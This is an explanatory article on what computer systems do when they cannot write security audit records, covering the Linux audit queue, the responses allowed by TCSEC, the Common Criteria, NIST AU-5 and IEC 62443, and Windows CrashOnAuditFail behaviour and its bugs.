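# Halt, refuse or drop: what a system should do when it can no longer write its audit trail

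## How an audit record is written, and what can be done when writing fails

An audit trail is the protected record of security-relevant actions on a computer system, such as logins, opening and deleting files, changes to users' permissions, and administrators' actions. Each entry typically records the time, the user, the kind of action, the object affected and whether the action succeeded. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense required computers to be able to keep an audit trail to earn its higher security ratings, and general-purpose operating systems such as Linux now have this ability.

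The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) calls for records detailed enough to trace each action to a specific person, or to the process that acted on that person's behalf. An audit trail also deters misuse, but only if would-be offenders know that it exists and that someone reads it. When an attack succeeds, investigators use the trail to work out the damage. Gaps hurt this last use most, because an investigator who finds no record of anyone copying a file can conclude that nobody copied it only if the system would have recorded the copying.

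A system may be unable to write a record because the disk is full, the hardware returns an error, or the recording program has crashed or fallen behind. It must then either do without the record or interfere with the action it was trying to record.

A failure to write audit records matters more than most failures because the audit mechanism belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. The National Computer Security Center placed both the recording mechanism and the switch that turns it on and off inside that base, and required the base to protect the trail from tampering and unauthorised readers. Anyone who can alter the recorder can act without leaving a trace. Unlike a printer failure, a recorder failure means that part of the security policy has stopped working. The cause may also be hard to tell from the outside,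 since the Center's guide notes that a long absence of data can be a sign that an intruder has tampered with the audit software.

### From the action to the archive

Linux is a convenient example because its code is public. To open a file, a program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Ellipsis* (Bansal, Kandikuppa and colleagues, 2022) describes how the audit system handles a call. A filter in the kernel compares the call with rules that the administrator has set. If a rule matches, the call is an auditable action, and the kernel builds a record, puts it in a queue in memory and returns control to the program.

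According to *auditctl(8)*, the manual page for the tool that configures kernel auditing, the kernel collects the details when a system call begins and writes the record when the call ends. If the call opens a file, the file is already open by the time the record is written. A system designed to prevent unrecorded actions therefore has to ensure there is room for the record before the action runs.

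Two further components empty the queue independently of the program. The first, kauditd, runs inside the kernel and sends each record to the second, auditd, a background process that writes it to disk. The records waiting in memory are called the backlog. Faith's *audit.c*, the kernel's source file for auditing, defines three queues for them: a main queue for new records, a retry queue for records that auditd temporarily could not accept, and a hold queue for records that arrive when there is no auditd to receive them.

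A record that auditd has written may not yet be on the disk, because operating systems collect writes in memory and pass them on in batches. Arch Linux's *auditd.conf*, the manual page for auditd's settings, describes options that range from doing nothing extra to get records onto the disk to forcing each one there as it arrives. By default, auditd forces out a batch after a set number of records, working in the background for speed. A power cut can therefore destroy records that auditd had already handled.

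The last step is to archive old log files, which a person or a script has to move to other storage before the disk fills. The National Computer Security Center insisted that there be a way to archive all of the audit data, however a system deals with a full disk. It also suggested forwarding the trail to a separate processor, which keeps a second copy safe from whatever happens to the first machine.

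### Where the path breaks

A record can fail to arrive at any of these steps, and no single component sees them all. An audit failure is any condition in which the system cannot store a required record. On Linux the main ones divide up like this:

| What goes wrong | What detects it |
|---|---|
| No memory left for a new record | The kernel, as it tries to create the record |
| Full queue | The kernel, while it is still handling the program's call |
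| Slow recorder | kauditd, when a send fails with a "try again" error |
| Dead recorder | kauditd, when auditd's end of the connection refuses the record |
| Write error | auditd, when the disk reports a fault |
| Full store | auditd, which watches the free space on the disk |
| Power failure | Nothing on the machine while the power is off |

The kernel handles audit records differently depending on whether auditd is slow or gone. If auditd is slow, Faith's code sends the records to the retry queue, on the assumption that auditd will catch up. If the connection is refused, the code treats auditd as gone and moves the waiting records to the hold queue in case a new auditd appears.

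The kernel and auditd detect failures separately, so each has its own settings for handling them. Answering a user's question on the Linux audit mailing list, Grubb (2013), in *What constitutes -f failure?*, explained that the kernel's failure setting covers only the kernel and that auditd's errors are handled according to auditd's own configuration. An administrator who sets a strict rule for one may therefore have left a lax rule for the other.

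Routine maintenance of log files can also fill the kernel's queue. When a log file reaches its size limit, auditd can run a script, and it stops logging while the script runs. According to the Arch Linux manual, the script has to be very quick, because records build up in the kernel until it finishes. Renaming old log files takes time too, and takes longer the more files there are.

### The possible responses

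A system that detects an audit failure can respond in six ways, several of which the 1987 guide listed for a full storage medium.

The system can *halt*, which means stopping the whole machine. This prevents unrecorded actions, but it also prevents useful work, and even users who had done nothing auditable lose their work. An abrupt halt also destroys the backlog still in memory, so a rule meant to protect the audit trail can lose several thousand records.

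A narrower response is to *refuse* only the action that cannot be recorded and keep the machine running, so programs that take no auditable actions carry on. But the administrator who comes to clear the disk takes auditable actions too, so a strict refusal would lock out the one person able to fix the problem. The Arch Linux manual describes a solution, which is to reserve enough disk space to record what administrators do in an emergency.

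A system that *blocks* makes the action wait until it can store the record. If the recorder catches up, the action is only delayed. If it never does, blocking amounts to a slow halt, as one program after another reaches an auditable action and stops. Blocking also needs an exception for the recorder. Faith's code never makes auditd wait for space in the queue, because auditd empties the queue and would be waiting for space that only it can free.

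To *drop* is to let the action proceed and lose its record. How bad this is depends partly on whether anyone can tell. A silent drop leaves no sign, but Linux keeps a running total of dropped records, called the lost counter, so an investigator at least learns that the trail has holes, though not what was in them. The counter can be the only clue. *Lost events during boot*, a post to the same mailing list, describes a machine that lost 73 events while starting up with no warning in the system log, although its trail held only 644 events and its queue had room for 8,192.

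*Overwriting* destroys the oldest records to make room for new ones, so every new action is still recorded. At 6,000 records a second and a kilobyte each, new records replace the entire contents of a 10-gigabyte log in under half an hour. Someone who can generate enough activity can therefore erase the evidence of an earlier act.

Finally, the system can *divert* new records to a second store and merge them into the trail later. This preserves both the action and the record, but it requires extra equipment and more maintenance. The National Computer Security Center wanted the temporary store to have the same protection as the regular one, because otherwise an attacker has a reason to fill the regular store and tamper with the temporary one. The temporary store can also fill up, and the system then needs one of the other five responses.

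Real systems chain these together. Linux, for instance, blocks for a limited time when its queue is full and then drops.

### Fail-secure, fail-open and fail-safe

Security engineers call a system *fail-secure* (or fail-closed) if it denies actions when something breaks, so that the security rule still holds, and *fail-open* if it lets actions continue without the rule. According to STIG Viewer's *V 54639* (2015), a US defence requirement for firewalls and similar devices, a firewall that fails open may let outside traffic in or inside information out, while one that fails securely passes no traffic.

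"Fail-safe" can mean the opposite of "fail-secure", though the two sound like synonyms. As the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the terms, a system that fails secure keeps its secure state, though the failure may still damage something. A system that fails safe prevents damage to specified data, property or life, though the failure may still compromise security.

An electric lock can be designed to release or stay shut when the power fails. Releasing lets people escape a fire, but it also lets a burglar get in by cutting the cable. No setting is right for both dangers, so the choice depends on which loss the building's owner fears more.

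By these definitions, halting and refusing are fail-secure, and so is blocking while the action actually waits. Dropping is fail-open, and so is overwriting, although it loses old records instead of new ones. Diverting keeps the rule in force until the second store runs out. Whether any response is fail-safe depends on what the machine does. On a computer that controls a medical device, losing a record is probably safer than stopping, but on a server full of secret documents, stopping everything may protect the data better. The Arch Linux manual describes environments like the second, where the audit trail matters so much that the system must deny access if it cannot create one.

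### Why a bigger queue does not settle it

A larger queue takes longer to fill, but it still fills if programs keep producing records faster than the recorder drains them. Suppose a queue holds 8,192 records, a size that *Lost events during boot* associates with machines set up to US defence rules (the kernel's default is 64). If programs produce 10,000 records a second and the recorder drains 6,000, the backlog grows by 4,000 a second and fills the queue in 8,192 / 4,000, or about 2 seconds.

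Once the queue is full, it can accept new records only as old ones leave, at 6,000 a second, so there is no room for the other 4,000 that arrive each second. If the system drops them, it loses 40% of its new records for as long as the overload lasts. If it blocks, it loses none, but all programs together can take only 6,000 auditable actions a second, and a job that needs a million of them takes 167 seconds instead of 100. Blocking also delays programs that contribute little to the overload. Even one that takes a single auditable action a minute has to wait behind the others if it happens to call while the queue is full.

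In general, with a queue of size *Q*, an arrival rate *a* and a lower drain rate *d*:

- time until the queue is full = *Q* / (*a* − *d*)
- share of records lost after that, if the system drops = 1 − *d* / *a*

*Q* appears only in the first line, so a queue ten times as large fills in about 20 seconds instead of 2, but the loss afterwards is still 40%. To get through an hour of this overload without losing records, the queue would need room for 14.4 million of them, or nearly 15 gigabytes of memory at a kilobyte each.

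A queue can absorb short bursts. If the same 10,000 records a second arrive for only two seconds and the rate then falls to 2,000, the queue takes in 8,000 surplus records and clears them in another two seconds, and no records are lost. A sensible administrator makes the queue large enough for the bursts that normally occur.

But a larger queue can lose more records in a crash. A record at the back of a full queue of 8,192 waits about 1.4 seconds before the recorder takes it. In a full queue of a million, it waits nearly three minutes, and a crash in that time destroys it, perhaps along with the record of whatever caused the crash. The Arch Linux manual gives a similar warning about the separate queue that auditd uses to pass records to other programs. A larger queue handles a flood of records better but may still hold unprocessed ones when auditd stops.

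A lasting fix has to make the system write records faster or produce fewer of them. The National Computer Security Center told designers to estimate the worst case, with many users on the system and every auditable action recorded, and to choose hardware that could keep up where possible. Bansal and colleagues instead reduced the number of records. Their system writes a single record for a sequence of calls that a program is known to repeat, which cut an autopilot program's logs by up to 93%. But it records unfamiliar behaviour in full, so it saves less when a machine starts doing something new.

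Neither measure helps once the recorder stops taking records altogether. At 10,000 new records a second, the queue of 8,192 then fills in 0.8 seconds and the queue of a million fills in 100 seconds.

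## What the security standards require when the audit store is full

Many people believe that the security standards require a system to halt when its audit store is full. One source for this belief is Microsoft's *Audit*, a reference page on the Windows setting that shuts a machine down when it cannot log. *Audit* describes the setting as a requirement for certification under class C2 of the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC) and under the Common Criteria. Microsoft repeats this for Windows 10 and 11.

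According to Microsoft, both standards require a system to prevent auditable actions that it cannot log, and the company "has chosen" to meet that requirement by halting. By that account, halting was a design decision, and a system that refused only the actions it could not log would also comply. The text of the standards may require less than Microsoft says.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense published the TCSEC, often called the Orange Book, in 1983 and revised it in 1985. It graded products in classes from D, the lowest, to A1. Audit requirements started at C2 and grew with each class up to B3.

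None of the audit clauses from C2 to A1 covers a full store or a failed write. A C2 system must be able to create and maintain an audit trail and protect it from tampering, unauthorised readers and destruction. The C2 clause lists the kinds of action the system must be able to record and the details each record must contain, and it requires that administrators be able to audit particular users. B1 adds security labels, such as "secret", to the records. B2 adds to this list actions that someone could use to leak information through shared storage. B3 adds live monitoring for signs of an imminent violation, and A1 adds no further audit requirements.

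The 1985 revision did not fill the gap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions, lists only two additions to the audit clauses. The first adds a catch-all, "other security relevant events", to the list of things to record, and the second requires B3 systems to stop suspicious activity if it continues.

The C2 clause requires a system to "be able to" record actions, which is weaker than requiring a record of every action. A defender of Microsoft's reading could argue that a trail with gaps is not being "maintained", but the National Computer Security Center also read the clause as requiring a capability. In its 1987 guide, the Center advised against recording nothing but accepted that an administrator might choose to, because the purpose was to provide the capability, not to impose it on users who did not want it. If a C2 system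 may run with auditing switched off, the class does not make recording a condition for every action.

This argument has a limit, because an administrator who switches auditing off knows that there will be no records, whereas a full disk can cause records to be lost without anyone choosing to lose them. A standard could sensibly let administrators switch auditing off but forbid losing records because the disk is full. The TCSEC does not mention that kind of loss.

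Evaluators also used official "interpretations" of the published criteria. *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)*, a document about the US evaluation programme, describes how these settled which reading of a requirement evaluators would accept when several were possible. Experienced evaluators drafted them, vendors could comment, and the National Security Agency approved the result. An interpretation could have required C2 products to offer prevention even though the Orange Book does not, so Microsoft may be right about what evaluators asked of Windows.

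### Five examples for a full medium

The National Computer Security Center did address the problem in its guide. If the storage medium fills up before anyone replaces it, the operating system must detect this and take "some appropriate action", for which the Center gave five examples:

| Example in the guide | Kind of response | Can actions go unrecorded? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the operator that the medium is full, then stop until someone reboots | Halt | No |
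| Put records on a temporary medium and move them later | Divert | Not until the temporary medium fills |
| Delay new actions or slow current ones, so that nothing needing a record goes ahead | Block | No |
| Stop until administrators make more space | Halt, without a reboot | No |
| Stop auditing entirely, if the security administrator so decides | Drop | Yes |

The last row suggests that prevention was not compulsory. The Center listed running with no audit trail as an option alongside stopping the machine, provided that a responsible person made the decision.

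The list omits overwriting. This fits the Center's insistence on a way to archive all audit data, because records overwritten before they are archived are lost.

The Center called stopping and rebooting a valid option but warned that it creates "a severe threat of denial-of-service attacks". Anyone who can produce enough auditable actions to fill the medium can deny everyone else use of the machine. The attacker may not need an account, because a failed login is also an auditable action. The Center gave no such warning about stopping until someone makes space, although this locks users out just as completely in the meantime. Waiting has an advantage over rebooting because records still in memory can survive.

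The guide's authority is limited. Its preface reserves "shall" for requirements found in the TCSEC and "should" for recommendations. By that convention, detecting a full medium is a requirement, but the TCSEC's audit clauses do not contain it. The Center also said that its examples were not the only acceptable designs and that evaluators were to judge products against the TCSEC alone. A vendor could therefore have defended a response to a full medium that the guide did not list.

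The guide also requires the system to audit whatever it does about the overflow, which is difficult when the audit store is full. The system would have to reserve space for that record or write it once space became available. The Center conceded that a response built into the system's logic might run automatically and leave no record. If that response is to stop auditing, the system loses audit events without recording that it has done so.

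### Where "last resort" comes from

The National Computer Security Center also wrote that halting the system "should be the last resort", but it was discussing the B3 rule on suspicious activity, not full audit stores.

A B3 system counts events that may point to an imminent violation, such as repeated failed logins, and alerts the security administrator when the count passes a threshold. If the events continue, the system must take the "least disruptive action" that ends them. The Center suggested locking the user's terminal or terminating the user's processes. It accepted any action that ended the activity, with halting as the last resort, and did not require vendors to prove that their choice was the least disruptive.

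In that situation the recorder is working normally and the system is reacting to what the records contain. The phrase "last resort" therefore applies to halting in response to intruders, not to halting on audit failure. The passage on a full medium gives five examples without ranking them, and lists halting first.

### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating security products. Government bodies in twelve countries contributed to it. Part 2 of the standard is a catalogue of security functions. An entry becomes a requirement only when someone selects it in a protection profile, which sets requirements for a type of product, or in a security target, which sets them for a single product. Evaluators then test the product against that document.

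In the current edition, CC:2022, the entry for a full audit store is FAU_STG.5, "Prevention of audit data loss". FAU_STG.4 covers an earlier stage, when the stored data exceeds a preset limit. Citations of either number should name the edition, because the numbering can change. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) is the same catalogue published as an international standard, and ISO has already marked it for revision. Common Criteria (2025) lists errors in CC:2022 and proposes corrections.

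FAU_STG.5 gives the profile's author three options for what the product does when the store is full:

- ignore the audited actions, which means letting them happen without a record;
- prevent them, except those of an authorised user with special rights;
- overwrite the oldest records.

The entry lists three options, then leaves a blank for any other actions and the conditions for taking them. Two of the three options lose records, despite the entry's title. The other prevents the audited actions, which amounts to refusing them, but exempts a privileged user so that someone can still clear the store.

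Halting the machine is not one of the three, although an author could write it into the blank as a stricter alternative.

Microsoft's claim is therefore too broad to describe Common Criteria certification in general. It would be correct for a version of Windows evaluated against a profile whose author had chosen prevention. But if a profile's author chose overwriting, a product that overwrote its oldest records would meet the same catalogue entry.

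FAU_STG.5 applies when the store is full, so it does not clearly cover a recorder that crashes while the disk still has room. FAU_STG.3 is broader in one respect, because it lets the author state how much of the stored audit data must survive if storage runs out, fails or is attacked. An author who permits overwriting could use it to guarantee, for example, that the latest 100,000 records survive. FAU_STG.3 protects only records already in the store, so it does not help when an action's record never reaches it.

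### NIST's control AU-5

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, mainly for organisations that run systems rather than vendors who build them. Control AU-5 covers audit logging failures.

The Gouvernement du Québec's *Intervention en cas d'échec du processus de journalisation des données de vérification* (2026), a French version of the control for audit logging failures, first requires an alert to designated staff within a period that the organisation sets. The organisation must also decide what else to do. *Response to audit processing failure* (Hsiao and Wu, 2022), a draft guideline that refers to the NIST catalogue, gives the examples of overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and generating no more records. An organisation can therefore satisfy the control with any of these three very different policies.

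TAMU-CC's *AU-5 Response to Audit Processing Failures*, a university's version of the control, covers hardware and software errors and failures in the mechanism that captures the records, as well as full storage. It allows different responses according to the type, location or severity of the failure. For example, an organisation could overwrite old records when a disk fills normally but shut the system down when recording stops without explanation, since an intruder might have disabled it.

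NIST's control AU-5 has five optional "enhancements". Open Security Architecture, an online copy of the catalogue, marks two of them as High, the level for systems where a failure would do the most damage. One requires a warning when the audit store reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity, and the other requires real-time alerts for failures the organisation has specified.

The fourth enhancement comes closest to requiring a halt. According to the text in SPARTA, a catalogue of threats to spacecraft and defences against them, the organisation must choose a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions, and specify which logging failures trigger it. The requirement does not apply if the system has another way to log.

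Even an organisation that adopts the enhancement can therefore keep its machine running. A partial shutdown might stop only the services whose actions need records, which would be close to refusing. A degraded mode must limit what the system does for the organisation's mission or business, but the wording does not require every remaining action to leave a record. A spacecraft in degraded mode might keep its radio and power systems running and still accept commands that it cannot log.

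### Industrial control and CR 2.10

Stopping a computer can be dangerous when it controls a pump or a furnace. IEC 62443-4-2, an international standard for the components of industrial control systems, requires a component to protect its essential functions when audit processing fails (CR 2.10). The TCSEC and the Common Criteria do not give those functions priority.

Hsiao and Wu wrote their guideline to apply CR 2.10 to the Civil Infrastructure Platform, a version of Linux for industrial equipment. Their stated aim is to protect critical system functions during an audit failure.

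The sample settings favour continued operation. The system emails an administrator when free space falls below 75 megabytes. It keeps six log files of up to 30 megabytes each and reuses that space as new records arrive. The text recommends suspending audit logging when the disk is full or faulty, but the example beside it only sends a warning to the general system log, and the machine keeps running in both cases.

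Overwriting old records leaves only a short history. Six files of 30 megabytes hold about 180,000 records of a kilobyte each. At 6,000 records a second, the rate used in the earlier examples, new records would replace all of them in 30 seconds, though a pump controller probably produces records far more slowly.

Hsiao and Wu nevertheless include shutting down among the possible responses, which is consistent with their aim if the machine that shuts down performs no essential function. An engineer's workstation could halt while the controller it configures keeps running. The controller itself could hold the pressure steady without records but refuse a new program until logging works again. CR 2.10 protects the essential functions, and an organisation can still apply a stricter rule to everything else.

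The guideline is a draft that was awaiting review by the platform's security group, so it shows how two engineers proposed to meet CR 2.10 and does not define compliance. They also note that the platform cannot meet the requirement without further work by application developers. This is reasonable, because a general-purpose operating system cannot determine which of its programs is keeping a furnace from overheating.

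### Which texts require a halt

| Text | Requirement when the audit store is full | Must the machine halt? |
|---|---|---|
| TCSEC audit clauses, C2 to A1 | None stated | No |
| National Computer Security Center guide | Detect the condition and take an appropriate action | No, but it may |
| Common Criteria, FAU_STG.5 | Do what the profile's author selected | Only if the author added it |
| NIST AU-5 | Alert staff and do what the organisation decided in advance | Only if the organisation chose it |
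| NIST AU-5, fourth enhancement | Shut down fully or partly, or run in a degraded mode, unless other logging exists | Only if the organisation chose a full shutdown |
| IEC 62443-4-2, CR 2.10 | Protect essential functions | No, and an essential function must carry on |

Direct instructions to shut down appear in the guides that the US defence department issues for configuring particular products, rather than in the general standards. STIG Viewer's *V 58473* (2017), an entry for an operating system, says the audit service should shut the computer down if it cannot audit, unless availability matters more. The guides differ by product. In the list on ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur*, the DB2 database must stop all auditable activity unless availability is paramount, while the DBN-6300, a network device, must overwrite its oldest records and keep running.

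## Halting the machine: Windows CrashOnAuditFail

An administrator can set Windows to halt whenever it fails to write a record to the Security log, its audit trail. The setting, CrashOnAuditFail, dates back to the Windows NT releases of the 1990s, and Microsoft links it to class C2.

### The three values

CrashOnAuditFail is a number in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Its full location is HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Control\Lsa. "Lsa" stands for Local Security Authority, the part of Windows that handles logons and produces audit records. Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail*, a reference entry for Windows Server 2003, gives the meaning of each value:

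| Value | Meaning | Who can log on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off: Windows keeps running even if it cannot write a record | Anyone |
| 1 | On: Windows halts if it cannot write a record | Anyone |
| 2 | On, and Windows has already halted for this reason | Administrators only |

Administrators can set CrashOnAuditFail to 0 or 1, and Windows sets it to 2. They can edit the value by hand or enable the policy "Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits", which sets it to 1. An organisation can send that policy to all its machines at once. Microsoft's *Issues that occur when the crashonauditfail registry value is set to 1* warns that if someone then sets one machine back to 0, the value returns to 1 the next time Windows applies the policy.

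A halt goes through these steps:

1. Windows tries to record an auditable action and fails.
2. It changes CrashOnAuditFail from 1 to 2.
3. It shows a blue screen with the stop error C0000244, "An attempt to generate a security audit failed", and every program on the machine stops.
4. After the restart, Windows finds the 2 and lets only members of the Administrators group log on.

Windows has to set CrashOnAuditFail to 2 before it crashes, because it can't write anything afterwards. The administrator can tell from this value why the machine stopped, and it keeps ordinary users out until someone has dealt with the cause.

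A halt is usually caused by a full log, but it can also happen when the queue of records waiting to be written to the log is full. Microsoft's *Bounds* describes this queue for Windows 2000. By default, it holds up to 12,288 records from the kernel. Above that limit, the Local Security Authority discards every new record until the queue has shrunk to 8,192. Windows gives no warning before or after the queue overflows, so with CrashOnAuditFail at 0 the records are lost silently.

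Because the two limits are far apart, Windows loses records in blocks. Suppose again that programs produce 10,000 records a second and the recorder drains 6,000. The recorder takes about 0.7 seconds (4,096 / 6,000) to shrink the queue from 12,288 records to 8,192, and Windows discards about 6,800 new records in that time. It then accepts everything for about a second, until the queue is full again. The overall loss is still 40%, but the trail has gaps of more than half a second in which the kernel's actions left no record.

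### Getting the machine back

Restarting the machine does not make room in the log. *When the Security Log Is Full*, a guide to Windows NT, gives the steps for recovery:

1. Restart the computer and log on as an administrator.
2. Archive the Security log, then clear it.
3. Change CrashOnAuditFail from 2 back to 1.
4. Restart again, so that the change takes effect.

An administrator must both clear the log and reset the value. According to Microsoft, Windows keeps ordinary users out until an administrator resets the value, even if the log has room again. If the value is reset but the log is not cleared, the next auditable action will halt the machine again. Microsoft says changes made through the policy have taken effect immediately since Windows Vista, so they no longer require the second restart.

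The administrator who recovers the machine may leave no record of doing so. On Windows NT, according to *When the Security Log Is Full*, the log is still full after the restart, so Windows records no auditable actions until someone clears it. Some exemption for administrators is unavoidable, but this one lets the people with the most power over the machine act unrecorded just after something has gone wrong. Reserving disk space for administrators' records, as on Linux, would allow these actions to be recorded.

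Archiving the log is optional in Microsoft's instructions for Windows 10 and 11. An administrator in a hurry to get a server running can clear the log without saving it, which destroys all the records the halt was meant to preserve.

For mail servers, Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail in effect* recommends a more cautious order. The administrator first deletes the registry value, saves and clears the log, restarts the server and checks that users can open a mailbox. The administrator then recreates the value, sets it to 1 and restarts again. The server runs for a while without the setting, but if users still cannot log on during that time, the administrator knows that CrashOnAuditFail is not the cause.

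### When a log counts as full

The log's size limit and its retention setting together decide whether it can ever be full. Older versions of Windows offered the first three of these retention settings, and later ones added the fourth to the same menu:

| Retention setting | What Windows does at the size limit | Effect if CrashOnAuditFail is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite as needed | Replaces the oldest records | The machine keeps running |
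| Overwrite records older than a set number of days | Replaces only records past that age | The machine halts if no record is old enough |
| Do not overwrite | Stops writing until someone clears the log | The machine halts |
| Archive when full | Saves the log to a file and starts an empty one | The machine halts only if it cannot save the file |

Windows usually halts because the security log is full. If the log is set to overwrite events as needed, Windows loses old records instead of halting, but it can still halt for another reason, such as a full audit queue.

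The second setting is the hardest to predict. The log fills up whenever *r* × *n* is greater than *S*, where *r* is the number of records the machine produces a day, *n* is the number of days Windows must keep each one, and *S* is the number of records the log can hold. Under a US defence requirement on STIG Viewer (2026), the Security log must hold at least a week of records, with 5 gigabytes given as an example of a typical week. At a kilobyte each, that is about 5 million records, or between eight and nine a second. If an administrator sets retention to seven days, a 5-gigabyte log has just enough room for a typical week. In a week with 10% more activity, the log fills after about 6.4 days and the machine halts. With overwriting as needed, the machine would keep running and lose only the oldest 15 hours of that week's records.

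Microsoft's *STOP 0xC0000244 when security log full* (2007) describes the crash on a full log as "by design" and suggests avoiding it by overwriting events as needed, auditing less, enlarging the log or turning auditing off. All of these except enlarging the log leave fewer records. Microsoft's *Users cannot access Web sites when the security event log is full* makes similar suggestions but says that preventing the lockdown "defeats the purpose" of CrashOnAuditFail. An organisation could set CrashOnAuditFail to 1 on every machine, satisfy an inspector who checks only that value, and still overwrite its old records every day.

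Enlarging the log did not always prevent a halt. According to Microsoft's *The event log stops logging events before reaching the maximum log size*, Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 could treat a log as full at roughly 200 to 600 megabytes, whatever limit the administrator had set. Microsoft says the problem could start at 200 to 300 megabytes on a server with a 4-gigabyte limit. With CrashOnAuditFail enabled, such a server could halt with its log at about 5% of the intended size.

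The update for that problem let Windows archive a full log automatically. Windows saves the log to a file, clears the log, continues recording and notes the new file's name in event 524. By default, it saves the file in the log's folder on the system disk. Microsoft tells administrators to move or delete these files before they fill the disk. Otherwise, archiving only postpones the halt. At 5 gigabytes a week, the files would fill 100 gigabytes of free space in 20 weeks.

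### Halts without a full log, and a full disk without a halt

Some machines running Windows NT 3.5 and 3.51 crashed every time they shut down. They had CrashOnAuditFail on and were auditing process tracking, which records when programs start and end. Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail Activates on Shutdown with ProcessTracking* traces the crashes to Windows trying to record the end of a process after it had stopped the logging service. The write failed, so Windows treated a normal shutdown as an audit failure and crashed.

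Microsoft corrected this in NT 4.0, but the same kind of crash kept coming back:

- In NT 4.0, the record that came too late was that of the user logging off, and Microsoft notes that the crash could happen even when the log was not full.
- In Windows 2000, it was the record of the shutdown itself, according to Microsoft.
- On Server 2003, the crash depended on timing, as Microsoft's *You receive a "Stop error 0xC0000244 {Audit Failed}" error message* explains.
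- On Vista and Server 2008, Microsoft's *You receive a stop error 0xc0000244 audit failed error message* (2017) blames a race condition, a fault that appears only when two things happen in an unlucky order. The repaired files date from September 2010.

A strict rule to halt on any audit failure is hard to apply during a shutdown. Shutting down a machine produces many auditable actions, and some will happen after the logging service has stopped, whatever order the designers choose. The service also cannot record that its own process has ended. The rule therefore needs a defined point in the shutdown after which a missing record no longer counts as a failure.

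These crashes stopped machines that were about to stop anyway, but they could still do harm. According to Microsoft, CrashOnAuditFail on Windows 2000 could be set to 2 after an ordinary shutdown and restart, so an administrator who restarted a server overnight could find in the morning that nobody else could log on. For NT, Microsoft's workarounds were to stop auditing process tracking or to stop auditing logons and logoffs. To keep CrashOnAuditFail on without these crashes, administrators thus had to give up some of their most useful records. Turning it off would prevent the crash, but the late record would still not be written. Microsoft's *The User Logoff Event ID 538 Is Not Logged* describes machines running Windows 2000, XP and Server 2003 on which the record of a logoff was missing after a restart.

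Windows 7 and Server 2008 R2 had a different fault. With both CrashOnAuditFail and automatic archiving turned on, the machine crashed when the log filled, although administrators could expect Windows to archive the log and carry on. Microsoft found that the logging service raised the stop error before trying to save the log. After the fix, whose files date from July 2011, the service raises the error only if it cannot save the log.

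The same two versions could also fail to halt when they should have. If the disk holding the log was full but the log had not reached its own size limit, Windows kept running even with CrashOnAuditFail on, and recorded nothing new. Microsoft explains that Windows treated "disk is full" and "log is full" as separate conditions and halted only for the second. The repaired files date from January 2011, more than a year after Windows 7 went on sale.

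This second fault is worse for security because an administrator will notice a needless crash, but a machine that fails to halt looks normal, and its administrator believes that unrecorded actions are impossible. Checking the registry value would not have revealed the problem, since it was correctly set to 1. An administrator could have found it only by filling the disk of a test machine and seeing whether it halted.

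### Servers that refused their users

After a halt, a server can restart and appear to work while locking out ordinary users. Microsoft describes this happening on its mail server, Exchange 2000. Users got an HTTP 503 error when they opened their mail in a browser, and they could not log on through Outlook. Administrators could still open their own mailboxes, so testing the server with an administrator's account would not have revealed the problem.

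When someone visits a public website without logging on, Microsoft's web server runs the request under a built-in account. Microsoft explains that these accounts are not administrators, so when CrashOnAuditFail was 2, Windows refused them and visitors saw an HTTP 500 error. Microsoft also reports that only administrators could log on to SQL Server in this state.

The error messages rarely showed that a full log was the cause. Depending on the program, users read that their credentials were invalid, that blank passwords were not allowed or that they had tried to log on outside permitted hours. Someone investigating them would check accounts and passwords first, and might take a long time to suspect the log.

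According to Microsoft, a full log always shut users out of a mail server with CrashOnAuditFail on, but only sometimes halted the machine with a stop error. Microsoft also describes servers that reported continual communication errors and ran very slowly after an administrator logged on.

On such a server, CrashOnAuditFail works more like refusing than halting, except that access depends on who the user is rather than on whether the action needs a record. Ordinary users cannot log on even to do something that needs no record, while administrators can take auditable actions that the full log cannot hold. Few actions go unrecorded because a server has few administrators, but administrators' actions can also do the most damage.

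For Exchange 2000, Microsoft told administrators to give up the rule by setting CrashOnAuditFail to 0, disabling the policy and no longer auditing logons. The later advice for mail servers, in *CrashOnAuditFail in effect*, was to set the value back to 1 and to save and clear the log regularly.

### What a halt guarantees

The one firm guarantee of a halt is that nobody can use the machine while it is stopped, and this can be valuable. Microsoft gives the example of a backup operator who restores some data and later denies it. If the machine had kept running with a full log, the operator could say that the missing record proved nothing. A halt rules out this defence because the machine does not run while the log is full.

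Halting prevents later unrecorded actions, but the guarantee does not cover the action that caused the halt. Windows halts after it fails to write a record, and by then the action may be over. In the crashes during shutdown, for example, the process had ended or the user had logged off before Windows tried to record the event.

Crashing the machine probably loses the queued records, as any abrupt halt would. On Windows 2000, a full queue holds about 12,288 records, which survive only if the machine saves a copy of its memory as it crashes and an investigator can extract them. If the burst is short, halting may therefore lose more records than dropping would. In the earlier example, a machine that dropped records would lose about 6,800 in 0.7 seconds but keep those already in the queue. Halting is better only if the overload would have continued, or if the actions it prevented mattered more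 than the records it destroyed.

A halt also erases other evidence held in the machine's memory, including the list of running programs, open network connections and any malicious program that was never written to disk. Halting cuts off an intruder who is using the machine, which may be what its owner wants most. But it destroys much of what an investigator would need to identify the intruder and learn what they were doing, just when the audit trail has become incomplete.

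Microsoft warns that the halt may also cause "irreparable damage" to the operating system, applications or data. The Windows file system keeps its own structure intact through a sudden stop, but applications' files may still be left unusable. For example, a database interrupted while saving a change may need repair.

### Microsoft's current advice

CrashOnAuditFail is off by default on ordinary computers, stand-alone servers, domain member servers and domain controllers (which manage an organisation's accounts), according to Microsoft's page for Windows 10 and 11. Microsoft says administrators can enable it depending on their audit requirements, but warns that the administrative burden can be significant, especially if the log never overwrites old entries.

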